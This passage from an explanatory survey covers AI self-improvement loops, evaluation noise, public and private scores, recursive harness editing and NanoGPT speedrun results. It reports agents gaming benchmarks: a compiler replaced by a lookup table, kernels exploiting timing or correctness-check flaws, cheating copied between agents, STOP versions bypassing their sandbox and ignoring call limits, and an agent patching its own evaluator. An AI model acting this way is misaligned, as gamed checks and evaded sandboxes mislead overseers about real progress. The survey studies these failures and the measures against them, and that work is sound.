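A better correction shrinks the measured gain towards zero. If the true effects of the candidates have variance $v$, and both the effects and the noise follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is

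$$\frac{v}{v + s^2/n} \times \text{measured gain},$$

where gains are relative to the average candidate. When the true effects vary as much as the noise does, half of the measured gain is real. When all the changes are useless, $v$ is zero and so is the corrected gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tests a correction of this type, which needs no extra evaluations. Across nine settings, its prediction of the real share of the gain was off by 0.10 on average, though it was much less precise for any single winner. The paper also tests a more direct method, in which the loop scores only its starting version and its final incumbent on "audit" items that it never used to select anything.

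### Public and private scores

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the agent has adapted to the particular questions in the test. Many harnesses therefore keep two scores. The agent uses a public score to decide what to try next, and the harness uses a private score, from data the agent never sees, to decide which candidate to accept. In AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues built to improve a research agent, each version of the agent works towards public scores on a set of tasks. The loop accepts a new version only if its solutions do better on private data.

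Overfitting shows up as a growing gap between the public and private scores. Suppose a candidate's public score rises over a long run from 70 to 80, 88 and 94, while its private score goes from 69 to 77, 78 and 74. The first step is a real improvement, but the last makes the candidate worse at the task even though it produces the best public score of the run.

A private score also becomes less trustworthy with use. If a loop chooses the best of 100 candidates by their private scores, the winner's private score is too high for the same reason as before. An unbiased final figure needs a third set of data that had no role in the search or the choice. Lee and colleagues searched and reported on the same tasks in TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands, because they considered the benchmark too small and expensive to split. Their harness passed 76.4 percent,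 compared with 74.7 percent for the hand-built harness that the search had started from, a difference of one or two tasks. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but that would not reveal a harness that scored well by luck.

An agent's results can decline over a long run for reasons other than overfitting. Earlier research agents, which chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, often got worse after many hours, and researchers blamed overfitting to the validation data. *AIRA2*, from Meta, fixed the data split in advance, hid the answers from the agent and computed every score outside its reach. It used one tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth to choose the final answer. In Kaggle competitions, the agent ranked at the 72nd percentile of human competitors after 24 hours and at the 76th after 72 hours. Without these rules,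 it stayed at about the 57th percentile.

The researchers then tested whether the choice of data for selecting the final answer mattered. It made little difference. If an agent had overfitted to the search data, selecting with that data should have given noticeably worse results. They conclude that the earlier declines came mostly from noisy, inconsistent evaluation, including lucky data splits. The new rules changed several things at once, though, so some of the improvement may have come from stopping agents from inflating their own scores. A bug could do even more damage than noise. In one run, faulty evaluation code gave a perfect score on any data, and the search made no further progress.

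*SpecBench* shows a much larger gap between public and private scores when agents write whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. The benchmark defines the gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}},$$

the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of held-out tests. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of which model they used. One database program passed all of them but only 35 percent of the held-out tests, because its separate features could not share information within a single query. Among programs under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

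Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but on the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. More tests helped when the agent could build the right program but had no signal to do so. They didn't help when the task was too hard, because the agent had more tests to satisfy and no better way to satisfy them.

### Reward hacking as a failure of measurement

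One of the largest gaps between visible and held-out scores on the compiler task came from a lookup table. An agent running on OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up each program in the table and printed the stored answer. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search selected the table because its visible score was higher.

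This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. It doesn't require the agent to intend deception. SpecBench examined the programs and found that deliberate tricks were rare and that most large gaps came from features that worked only in isolation. Either way, the loop's evaluator gives a high score to a program that doesn't deserve it.

A loop is especially prone to reward hacking because it makes many attempts and keeps the highest score. Suppose one proposal in 200 exploits a flaw that adds 20 points to the score, while a legitimate proposal adds at most 1. Someone who tries a single proposal will almost never see the exploit, but a loop that tries 200 has a $1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$ probability of finding it at least once. The loop will then build on the exploit, because no legitimate change adds as many points.

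In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that wrote GPU kernels, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users tried the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown instead. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company apologised and said it would revise its results.

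Other researchers saw similar tricks that year when they trained models to write kernels. A small model in *Kevin* (2025) often copied the reference code or kept it as a fallback for when the new kernel failed. The researchers switched to a stronger model, which sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the slow one untouched. They then gave no reward to any answer that still called the standard library's operations. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a second model inspects the code whenever a score jumps sharply, with the three most similar known cheats in its prompt. Training also limits how much any one sudden jump can count.

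Better models have not solved the problem. The agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* had access to the entire project, including the code that timed their kernels. Some of the kernels did the calculation once, saved the answer and returned it on every later run. These kernels passed the correctness check and showed an enormous speedup that would be worthless in practice. People on that project don't edit the kernels, but they write the evaluation rules and enforce the ones against cheating.

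A badly chosen score can cause the same problem without any trick. Jaiswal ran an autoresearch loop on simulated robots, one of which had to push a plug into a socket. Making the robot push deeper raised its reward but lowered the number of successful insertions.

### Speedups that vanish in real training

Before building SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues measured how often faster chip code is useful outside its test. They gave agents 43 kernel tasks, covering operations that language models use constantly, such as attention and normalisation. The agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into complete training programs and measured how fast those ran. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster in isolation but training failed or was no faster.

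The tests covered Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 steps per run and three runs per task. Across all the setups, 73.8 percent of the results were reward hacking by this definition. For example, a kernel can run faster in its test by leaving out the gradients, which the test doesn't need but training needs to work out how to adjust each weight. Other kernels handled only the array sizes in the test, or changed the numerical precision for the whole program.

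The definition also covers honest work. Suppose an operation takes up 2 percent of training time and a new kernel makes it 1.5 times as fast. Training time falls by about 0.7 percent, which ordinary variation in timing could easily hide. The 73.8 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents cheat. It better indicates how often an isolated speedup brings no measurable benefit in training, which matters more to anyone who hopes to train the next model faster.

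With more search, the share of tasks with an isolated speedup exceeded the share with a real one by a wider margin, which grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The agents apparently found most of the real gains early and then increasingly found changes that helped only in the test.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy called retrospection. At certain points, the harness gave the model its earlier attempts and scores and prompted it to check whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, the harness included the warning in later prompts. Without retrospection, the hacking rate was 78.5 percent. Reviewing after every new best score reduced it to 59.1 percent, and reviewing at a random 15 percent of steps reduced it to 61.5 percent, but reviewing at 10 or 20 percent of steps did not reduce it. It is hard to see why 15 percent would work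 when 10 and 20 do not, so the experiment needs repeating.

Retrospection was no more dependable on a second benchmark, a set of ten programming-contest problems. The hacking rate there was 44.1 percent without retrospection and 64.8 percent with a review after every new best score. The model can recognise a suspicious result, but its next proposal still has to beat the same flawed score. Private scoring may work better. In AIDE², the hacking rate on kernel tasks fell from 55 to 32 percent as the agent improved, although nobody has shown that the private scores caused the fall.

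### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many loops now run several agents that can see one another's work, so one agent can copy another's exploit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions of each experiment fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents were told not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by recognising the test's input and returning the expected wrong answer.

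Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The harness automatically labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round 33 percent cheated, although the record was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

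Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In one experiment, cheats spread among agents even though a model judge caught nearly all of them. The judge reviewed each submission before it went into the record and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. That is far better than the 63 percent detection rate above, though the judge had only one kind of cheat to look for. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 went on to cheat. Agents could learn from the label whether cheating was allowed, but they could still learn from the code how to do it, and no honest program could pass the test.

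Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents kept silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of agents without one. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

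Vaid tested several remedies:

| Remedy | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One honest warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two honest warnings, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |
| Honest warnings in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |
| A line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test is faulty (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 95% | 81% |
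| The same note (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |

Warnings worked much better when the cheat was not yet labelled in the record. In that case 20 percent of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 82 percent when the cheat was already labelled as accepted. Starting afresh also seems to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70 percent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

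These experiments are harsher than most real loops, in which an honest candidate can usually earn a good score. But the shared record closely resembles the memory of a self-improvement loop. AlphaEvolve's harness, for example, puts earlier high-scoring programs into each new prompt, so a program that scored well by exploiting a flaw could serve as an example for many others. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.

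## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that improves its own harness uses the improved version on its next job, which may be another change to the harness. Writing a better training script or GPU kernel doesn't change the agent itself. The model's weights stay fixed while the harness changes, so a research group can run this loop without training anything, as long as it can pay for access to someone else's model.

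### The first self-editing programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early system of this kind around a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself. It only needs a score for improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues used the average result when an improver works on a set of tasks:

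$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L)).$$

Here $I$ is the improver and $L$ is the language model. Each task in the set $D$ has a starting solution $s$ and a scoring function $u$. In every round, the current improver rewrites its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones, and a program has to predict the labels of new strings even though some of the labels it is given are wrong. GPT-4's average score on fresh puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. One improver produced this way also beat the original on five other tasks, by widely varying amounts. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, its solutions scored 75.1 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for the original's. On a problem about assigning facilities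 to locations, the scores were 22.1 and 20.6 percent.

GPT-4 often rewrote the improver as a known search method, such as a genetic algorithm or a beam search, which keeps several good versions and tries to improve each. Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, only 12 percent of runs gained 3 percent or more, and the average fell, partly because some edits that were harmless in a short solution broke the improver's own code. Zelikman and colleagues caution that even with GPT-4, an improver that does better on tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

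The nested scoring in this approach requires many model calls. If an improver can call the model up to 20 times per task, scoring one new improver on five tasks takes up to 100 calls, and comparing ten takes up to 1,000 in a single round.

The experiment was also early evidence of safety risks. Across 10,000 rewrites, 0.42 percent of GPT-4's versions appeared to bypass the sandbox meant to contain them, and a written warning in the code did not reduce the rate. The model's comments included reasons for doing so, such as efficiency. The improver also had limits on how often it could call the model. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce these limits, versions that ignored them scored better, so the loop selected those versions.

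STOP worked on small algorithmic puzzles. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, began with a full coding agent, SICA, which could open files, run commands and pass parts of a job to other agents. In each round, the harness tests the newest version on several benchmarks. The best version so far then reads the records of its predecessors, chooses an improvement and programs it. "Best" takes in money and time as well as accuracy:

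$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{300}\right)\right),$$

where $p$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost per problem in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. These weights are rather generous to a fast, cheap agent. One that gave up immediately and spent nothing would earn 0.5, the same as one that solved half the problems with half the allowed money and time.

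SICA's success rate on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified started at 17 percent and reached 53 percent in the fourteenth of 15 rounds. The last version scored 51 percent. The run mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost about $7,000. Three successive versions near the end scored 44, 27 and 53 percent. With only 50 problems, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so the overall rise is clear, but the better versions can't be reliably ranked.

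SICA's first version could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. It soon wrote tools that replace just the affected lines, and later a tool that finds where a piece of code is defined. Robeyns and colleagues note that many of the early gains came from faster editing, because a five-minute limit on each problem had held down the starting score.

A second run, on mathematics and science questions, brought little improvement. The agent handed many of these questions to o3-mini, a reasoning model that scores 87 and 79 percent on the two benchmarks by itself, but the whole agent averaged 76 percent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that steps added to help the model reason may have interrupted its reasoning. A better harness seems to help more with tasks that require actions, such as finding and changing the right file, than with tasks that require only reasoning.

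### Choosing which ancestor to edit

SICA always uses its best version to make the next one, which left it dependent on its early ideas. If the first was poor, such as an elaborate way to cache open files, later ones tended to be variations on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code, and any of them may become the parent of the next. An agent is more likely to be a parent if it scores well and less likely if it already has many children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, describes one feature that would help, and adds it to a copy of its code.

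Zhang and colleagues report a run of about two weeks that produced 80 new agents and raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 20 to 50 percent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark with problems in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a greedy loop would have discarded both.

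The agents made some of the same changes as SICA, such as adding tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and use a model to pick the best one. Several attempts take more compute than one, so part of the higher score may come from the extra compute rather than a better method.

The improved harness also helped a model other than the one that wrote it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19.0 percent and the improved one 59.5 percent. The improvements transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench.

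Two control experiments help explain the gains. In one, the loop always edited the latest working agent instead of drawing on an archive, and a bad edit made later progress harder. In the other, the original agent made every edit, so improved agents never used their new skills on the next version. Progress in this control was good at first but soon tapered off. The full system did better than both. The second control matters more for recursion because it suggests that improved agents were better at making the next improvement. But the original agent was deliberately basic, with only a command line and a tool that rewrote whole files, so almost any repair would make it a better editor of its own code.

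An archive also creates a new problem, which is that the agent with the highest score may not be the best parent. Suppose agent A solves 50 percent of the tasks and its three children solve 47, 48 and 49 percent, while agent B solves 44 percent and its children solve 51, 52 and 55 percent. A is the better programmer, but B is the better ancestor. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers include Schmidhuber, chooses parents by the success of their descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), its measure is called "clade-level metaproductivity", from the biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Zhou and colleagues write an idealised version of an agent's value as a parent:

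$$\Psi(A; C) = E\left[\max_{A' \in \{A\} \cup \mathrm{Desc}_C(A)} u(A')\right].$$

Here $u(A')$ is an agent's coding score, and $\mathrm{Desc}_C(A)$ is the set of descendants that the search produces from $A$ with a budget of $C$. The best parent therefore depends on how much compute is left. If there is only enough for one more child, A may be the safer choice because it already scores 50 percent, but if there is enough for fifty, B's descendants look more promising. A real search can only estimate this value, and it has little evidence about a new agent until it has used compute to create and test some of that agent's children.

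These benchmark scores are now mainly of historical interest, because recent models solve far more than half of SWE-bench Verified with an ordinary harness. The scores also don't show whether a loop can improve a harness that people have spent years refining.

### AIDE²: one loop inside another

Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, tested this in September 2026 with a system called AIDE². It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent $a$ works on a task $t$ by editing code and looking at a public score. It continues until it has spent a fixed number of dollars and then hands in one solution. The harness tests that solution on private data and gives it a score, $p_t$. After the agent has worked on all $T$ tasks, its grade is the average of the private scores:

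$$g(a) = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T}{T}.$$

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the current version's code. The new version does all the research tasks, and it replaces the current version only if it gets a higher grade. The tasks cover training models, solving optimisation puzzles from programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

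AIDE² gives every version of the agent the same budget for a given task, which covers both the agent's tokens and the cost of running its solutions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could score higher by making more attempts, but in AIDE² extra attempts at one step leave less money for later steps. The outer agent tried several times to have multiple model calls vote on an answer, but the loop never accepted the change. The outer agent wrote in its analyses that the votes used up money that could have paid for more search.

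Testing a candidate costs far more than proposing one, so Srikanth and colleagues used an expensive model, Claude Opus 4.7, to propose candidates in the outer loop and a cheap one, Gemini 3 Flash, to test them in the inner loop. The research agent being rewritten began as a stripped-down version of AIDE. The agent that rewrote it was Weco's commercial research agent, which people had spent two years developing.

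The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scores 0.749 by the same measure. In two more runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites. Across all three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score. A loop without private data might have accepted them.

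The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the seven may have been accepted by chance. The final grade of 0.778 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many noisy grades. Results on tasks that were not used in the selection are better evidence.

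### Results on outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four such benchmarks. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests. They used 22 of the 75 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench and all 18 machine-learning tasks in FML-bench. On WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the physics code of a weather-forecasting model, a task unlike any of the selection tasks. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks, and the ± figures are standard errors.

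| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest rating) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

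The final agent scored higher than the starting agent on all four, so its gains were not confined to the tasks used in the loop. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less consistent. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but even the stripped-down starting agent matched the human-built one there. On MLE-bench the lead is about one standard error of the difference, and on FML-bench the two are practically equal. On the weather task, both evolved agents found the same kind of change in all three runs, while the starting and human-built agents each found something comparable in at most one. That difference is striking, but it comes from a single task with few runs.

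Most of the improvement came in the first half of the run. Between steps 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score rose clearly.

The new harness also helped models that were not used in the inner loop. On ALE-Bench, with a larger budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, compared with 1796 for the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in the starting harness. However, 48 of the starting agent's runs at that budget ended early because its prompts outgrew the context window, so fixing that one problem may account for part of the gain. On MLE-bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

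Reward hacking also fell, though the loop never selected for that. The test used 38 pairs of a GPU kernel and a training program, a type of task the loop had not used for selection. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but kept less than half of that speedup in training, or if it crashed in training. The rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent after step 47 and 32 percent for the final agent, compared with 39 percent for the human-built agent. The number of such kernels fell from 21 to 12, only three fewer than for the human-built agent.

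### What the final agent changed in itself

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring script. The final agent sorts its scripts into five styles, among them "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". It usually chooses a style with UCB1, the rule that balances good results against neglected options, and then improves the best script in that style. In Zou and colleagues' comparison of search strategies, the agent that applied UCB1 to a growing tree came last. Applying it to five styles may avoid that problem, because over 100 steps each style gets about 20 attempts on average, enough to judge it by. At every fifth step, the agent also takes its best script of any style and tries to improve it in a different one, so it can change direction without starting over when one approach stops making progress.

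Its memory changed even more. The starting agent put the full history of the search into each prompt for a new or improved script. The final agent included only a short summary, plus up to three recent error messages if at least 15 percent of its scripts crashed. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-bench. When the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts leave money for more search steps. But FML-bench limits the number of steps instead, and the final agent outperformed the starting agent there too, so the savings can't fully explain the improvement.

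Another change repaired the evaluator. One task's private scoring script failed on every test case if any one failed, and the final agent's code contains a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the flaw rather than exploiting it. But code written inside the loop still affected how the loop calculated a private score, which Karpathy's rule against editing `prepare.py` is meant to prevent. Some of the rise in the grade may come from this repair rather than from better research.

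Nobody knows which changes matter most. Srikanth and colleagues describe the final agent as complex and hard to interpret, and some of its parts may be useless leftovers from earlier steps.

### The ignition test

In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, and its own code never changed. The improved agents only did research tasks. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted version becomes the code that the next round edits. A stricter definition also requires each gain to make the next one easier to find. The main run could not show this because the agent looking for gains was the same at step 99 as at step 1. The run resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment with a fixed editor, but it used a much better editor.

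Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test to find out whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. The agent from step 47 did the rewriting in the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent did it in three other runs. In all six runs, the agent being improved started as a separate copy of the step-47 agent. If the improved agent had produced clearly better successors than the human-built one, it would have permanently replaced it in the outer loop, and the process might have begun to accelerate.

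The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the human-built agent after about 40. That could mean the improved agent needs fewer experiments, but three runs of each are too few to tell. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

A clear answer would take a lot of compute. Suppose final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.01, and the true difference $d$ between the two agents is 0.005. By the usual rule of $16(s/d)^2$, the test would need 64 runs of each agent. At the pace of the main run, 50 steps take about four days, so the 128 runs would take more than 500 days in total, although many could run in parallel. Srikanth and colleagues decided that even a modest number of extra runs would cost too much. Compute therefore limits what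 researchers can learn about recursion, as well as how fast a recursive system could improve.

The tie is still informative because the step-47 agent rewrote research agents about as well as an agent that people had spent two years developing, even though the loop had selected it for doing research tasks, not for rewriting agents. But the test compared it only with that agent, so the step-47 agent may have been no better at rewriting than the original stripped-down agent. A third set of runs, with the original agent in the outer loop, would have shown whether the accepted rewrites had improved this ability.

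The Darwin Gödel Machine remains the more positive evidence, since improved editors beat a fixed one there. The two results don't necessarily conflict. An agent that can only overwrite whole files has a lot of room to get better at editing code, whereas a competent research agent may already be close to the best rewriter its model allows. If so, harness changes could help an agent make further improvements a lot at first, and then hardly at all until a better model arrives.

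### What the score leaves open

A score determines which changes survive, but not which ones an agent tries. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether a few lines about values in an agent's instructions would affect which changes it tried. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, improved both a program for solving a task and the tools it used for that work, while the harness stayed fixed.

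The value statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. One set favoured openness to change, with an instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" over a small, safe adjustment, and its opposite favoured conservation. Another pair contrasted self-enhancement with concern for others. One control had no values, and a second had irrelevant text of similar length. Liang and colleagues ran each of the six versions ten times on each of six tasks, for a total of 360 runs. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, which made 5,400 sessions in all.

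The comparisons between groups of runs use Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run from the first group beats one from the second, minus the chance of the reverse. On a contest problem from ALE-Bench, every openness run beat every conservation run, a delta of +1.00. Over all six tasks, the delta was +0.58. Compared with no values, openness helped (+0.38) and conservation hurt (−0.27). The irrelevant text had almost no overall effect (−0.06).

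The advantage did not hold on the sliding-tile game 2048, where openness and conservation did about equally well (−0.02) and concern for others did much worse than no values (−0.88). The irrelevant text also lowered scores on that game (p = 0.037), but in a table of 30 such comparisons, one or two results like that would occur by chance.

The values also affected which algorithms the agent wrote. The ALE-Bench problem is to draw a polygon under certain constraints. All the conservation runs kept a method that searches column by column, while all the openness runs replaced it with a freer search over cells or a graph-based method. Openness also led to longer and more complex programs, which language-model reviewers rated as harder to maintain on the two tasks where Liang and colleagues examined maintainability. Some of the higher scores may therefore mean more maintenance work later.

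Values mattered more when the agent had more freedom. In a second version of the 2048 task, where the agent could adjust the settings of a fixed game-playing engine but not write its own, the gap between the best and worst average scores shrank from 1.81 to 0.70 standard deviations. Openness kept its advantage over conservation with the cheaper Claude Sonnet but lost it with Claude Haiku, which barely improved its programs under either set of values.

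An agent that can rewrite its harness can usually rewrite its instructions too. Liang and colleagues let the agent revise its values in every session on the ALE-Bench problem. The differences between the groups shrank to about a third of their original size, as openness runs got worse and conservation runs got better. Most of the revised value statements became specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. At least on this one problem, the values people had chosen lost much of their influence once the agent could edit them.

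## Agents that improve how language models are trained

An agent that rewrites its own harness still depends on a model that somebody else trained. If agents could also improve the training itself, the next model could be cheaper or better. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest run by the machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its validation loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. (This is a loss per token, so it isn't comparable with the bits per byte in Karpathy's loop.)

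The contest has several tracks, and agents have worked mainly on two. On the time track, the score is how long training takes on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants may change almost anything in the script, including the GPU kernels and the model's design. On the optimizer track, the score is the number of training steps. The optimizer is the algorithm that calculates how to change the weights based on the model's errors on each batch of text. Contestants may change the optimizer, its settings and the starting weights, but not the model or the data.

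The optimizer track doesn't count training time, so a slow recipe can win. A new optimizer that needs 10 percent fewer steps but takes 15 percent longer per step would set a record there, even though training would take 3.5 percent longer overall.

### What people and agents added to the time track

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on the time track, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. In April 2026 a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the records by the depth of their ideas, with help from Claude Code. "Shallow" records adjust a setting or install a newer library, and "moderate" ones need some expertise. "Deep" records contain a new idea or an unexpected use of an old one. A "breakthrough" is new research that others widely adopt. One example is the optimizer Muon, introduced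 with the third record, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used.

Shallow and moderate ideas together sped up training by a factor of about 21, out of a total of 31, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One contestant made training 30 percent faster mostly by switching to a newly released library for attention. So an agent could make a lot of progress in this contest without original ideas, at least while there are still published techniques to try. Those techniques seem to be running out. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records rest on ideas that contestants invented for the speedrun.

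In 2025 agents had trouble even reproducing training speedups that people had already found. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* has 19 tasks. In each, the agent starts with the training script from one speed record and tries to match the speed of the next. It may also get a hint, which ranges from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. The score is the share of the speedup that the agent recovers. If people had cut the time from 200 seconds to 180, an agent that reached 190 would score 50 percent. The best agents, with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered less than half.

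By March 2026, four new records credited an agent together with a human partner. *Aster* (2026) reports that Locus made training 0.9 percent faster, Hiverge 1.3 percent and Aster 1.6 percent. Aster cut training time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations, mainly by changing how the GPU kernels load data from memory and by removing repeated calculations. The fourth agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the script's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

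METR's researcher rated all four records as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. This is weak evidence that agents lack deep ideas, because four recent human records picked at random could easily get the same ratings. The record list also omits failed attempts, the compute each agent used, and how much its human partner steered it.

METR later ran six agents itself, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds, with a limit of five days and $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final scripts were no faster than the original when METR timed them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. Even so, METR thought that only about 70 percent of the best models' changes would meet the standards of the contest's maintainer. (METR used the same runs to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents.)

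*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) shows how agents build on false improvements, using 310 experiments from eight agent runs on the speedrun. When an agent judged a result to be an improvement, it was right only 16 percent of the time, yet later experiments built on 91 percent of these results. Of the results that agents judged not to be improvements, only 1 percent had beaten the best so far.

### Two agents with internet access

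The optimizer track is newer. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked on this track for two weeks, ending in mid-May. Together they made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. That averages 1.4 GPU-hours per run, or roughly ten minutes on a machine with eight GPUs. Claude got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

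Most of their successful recipes are variations on Muon. For each matrix of weights, training produces a matrix of proposed changes, $G$, which we can write as

$$G = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

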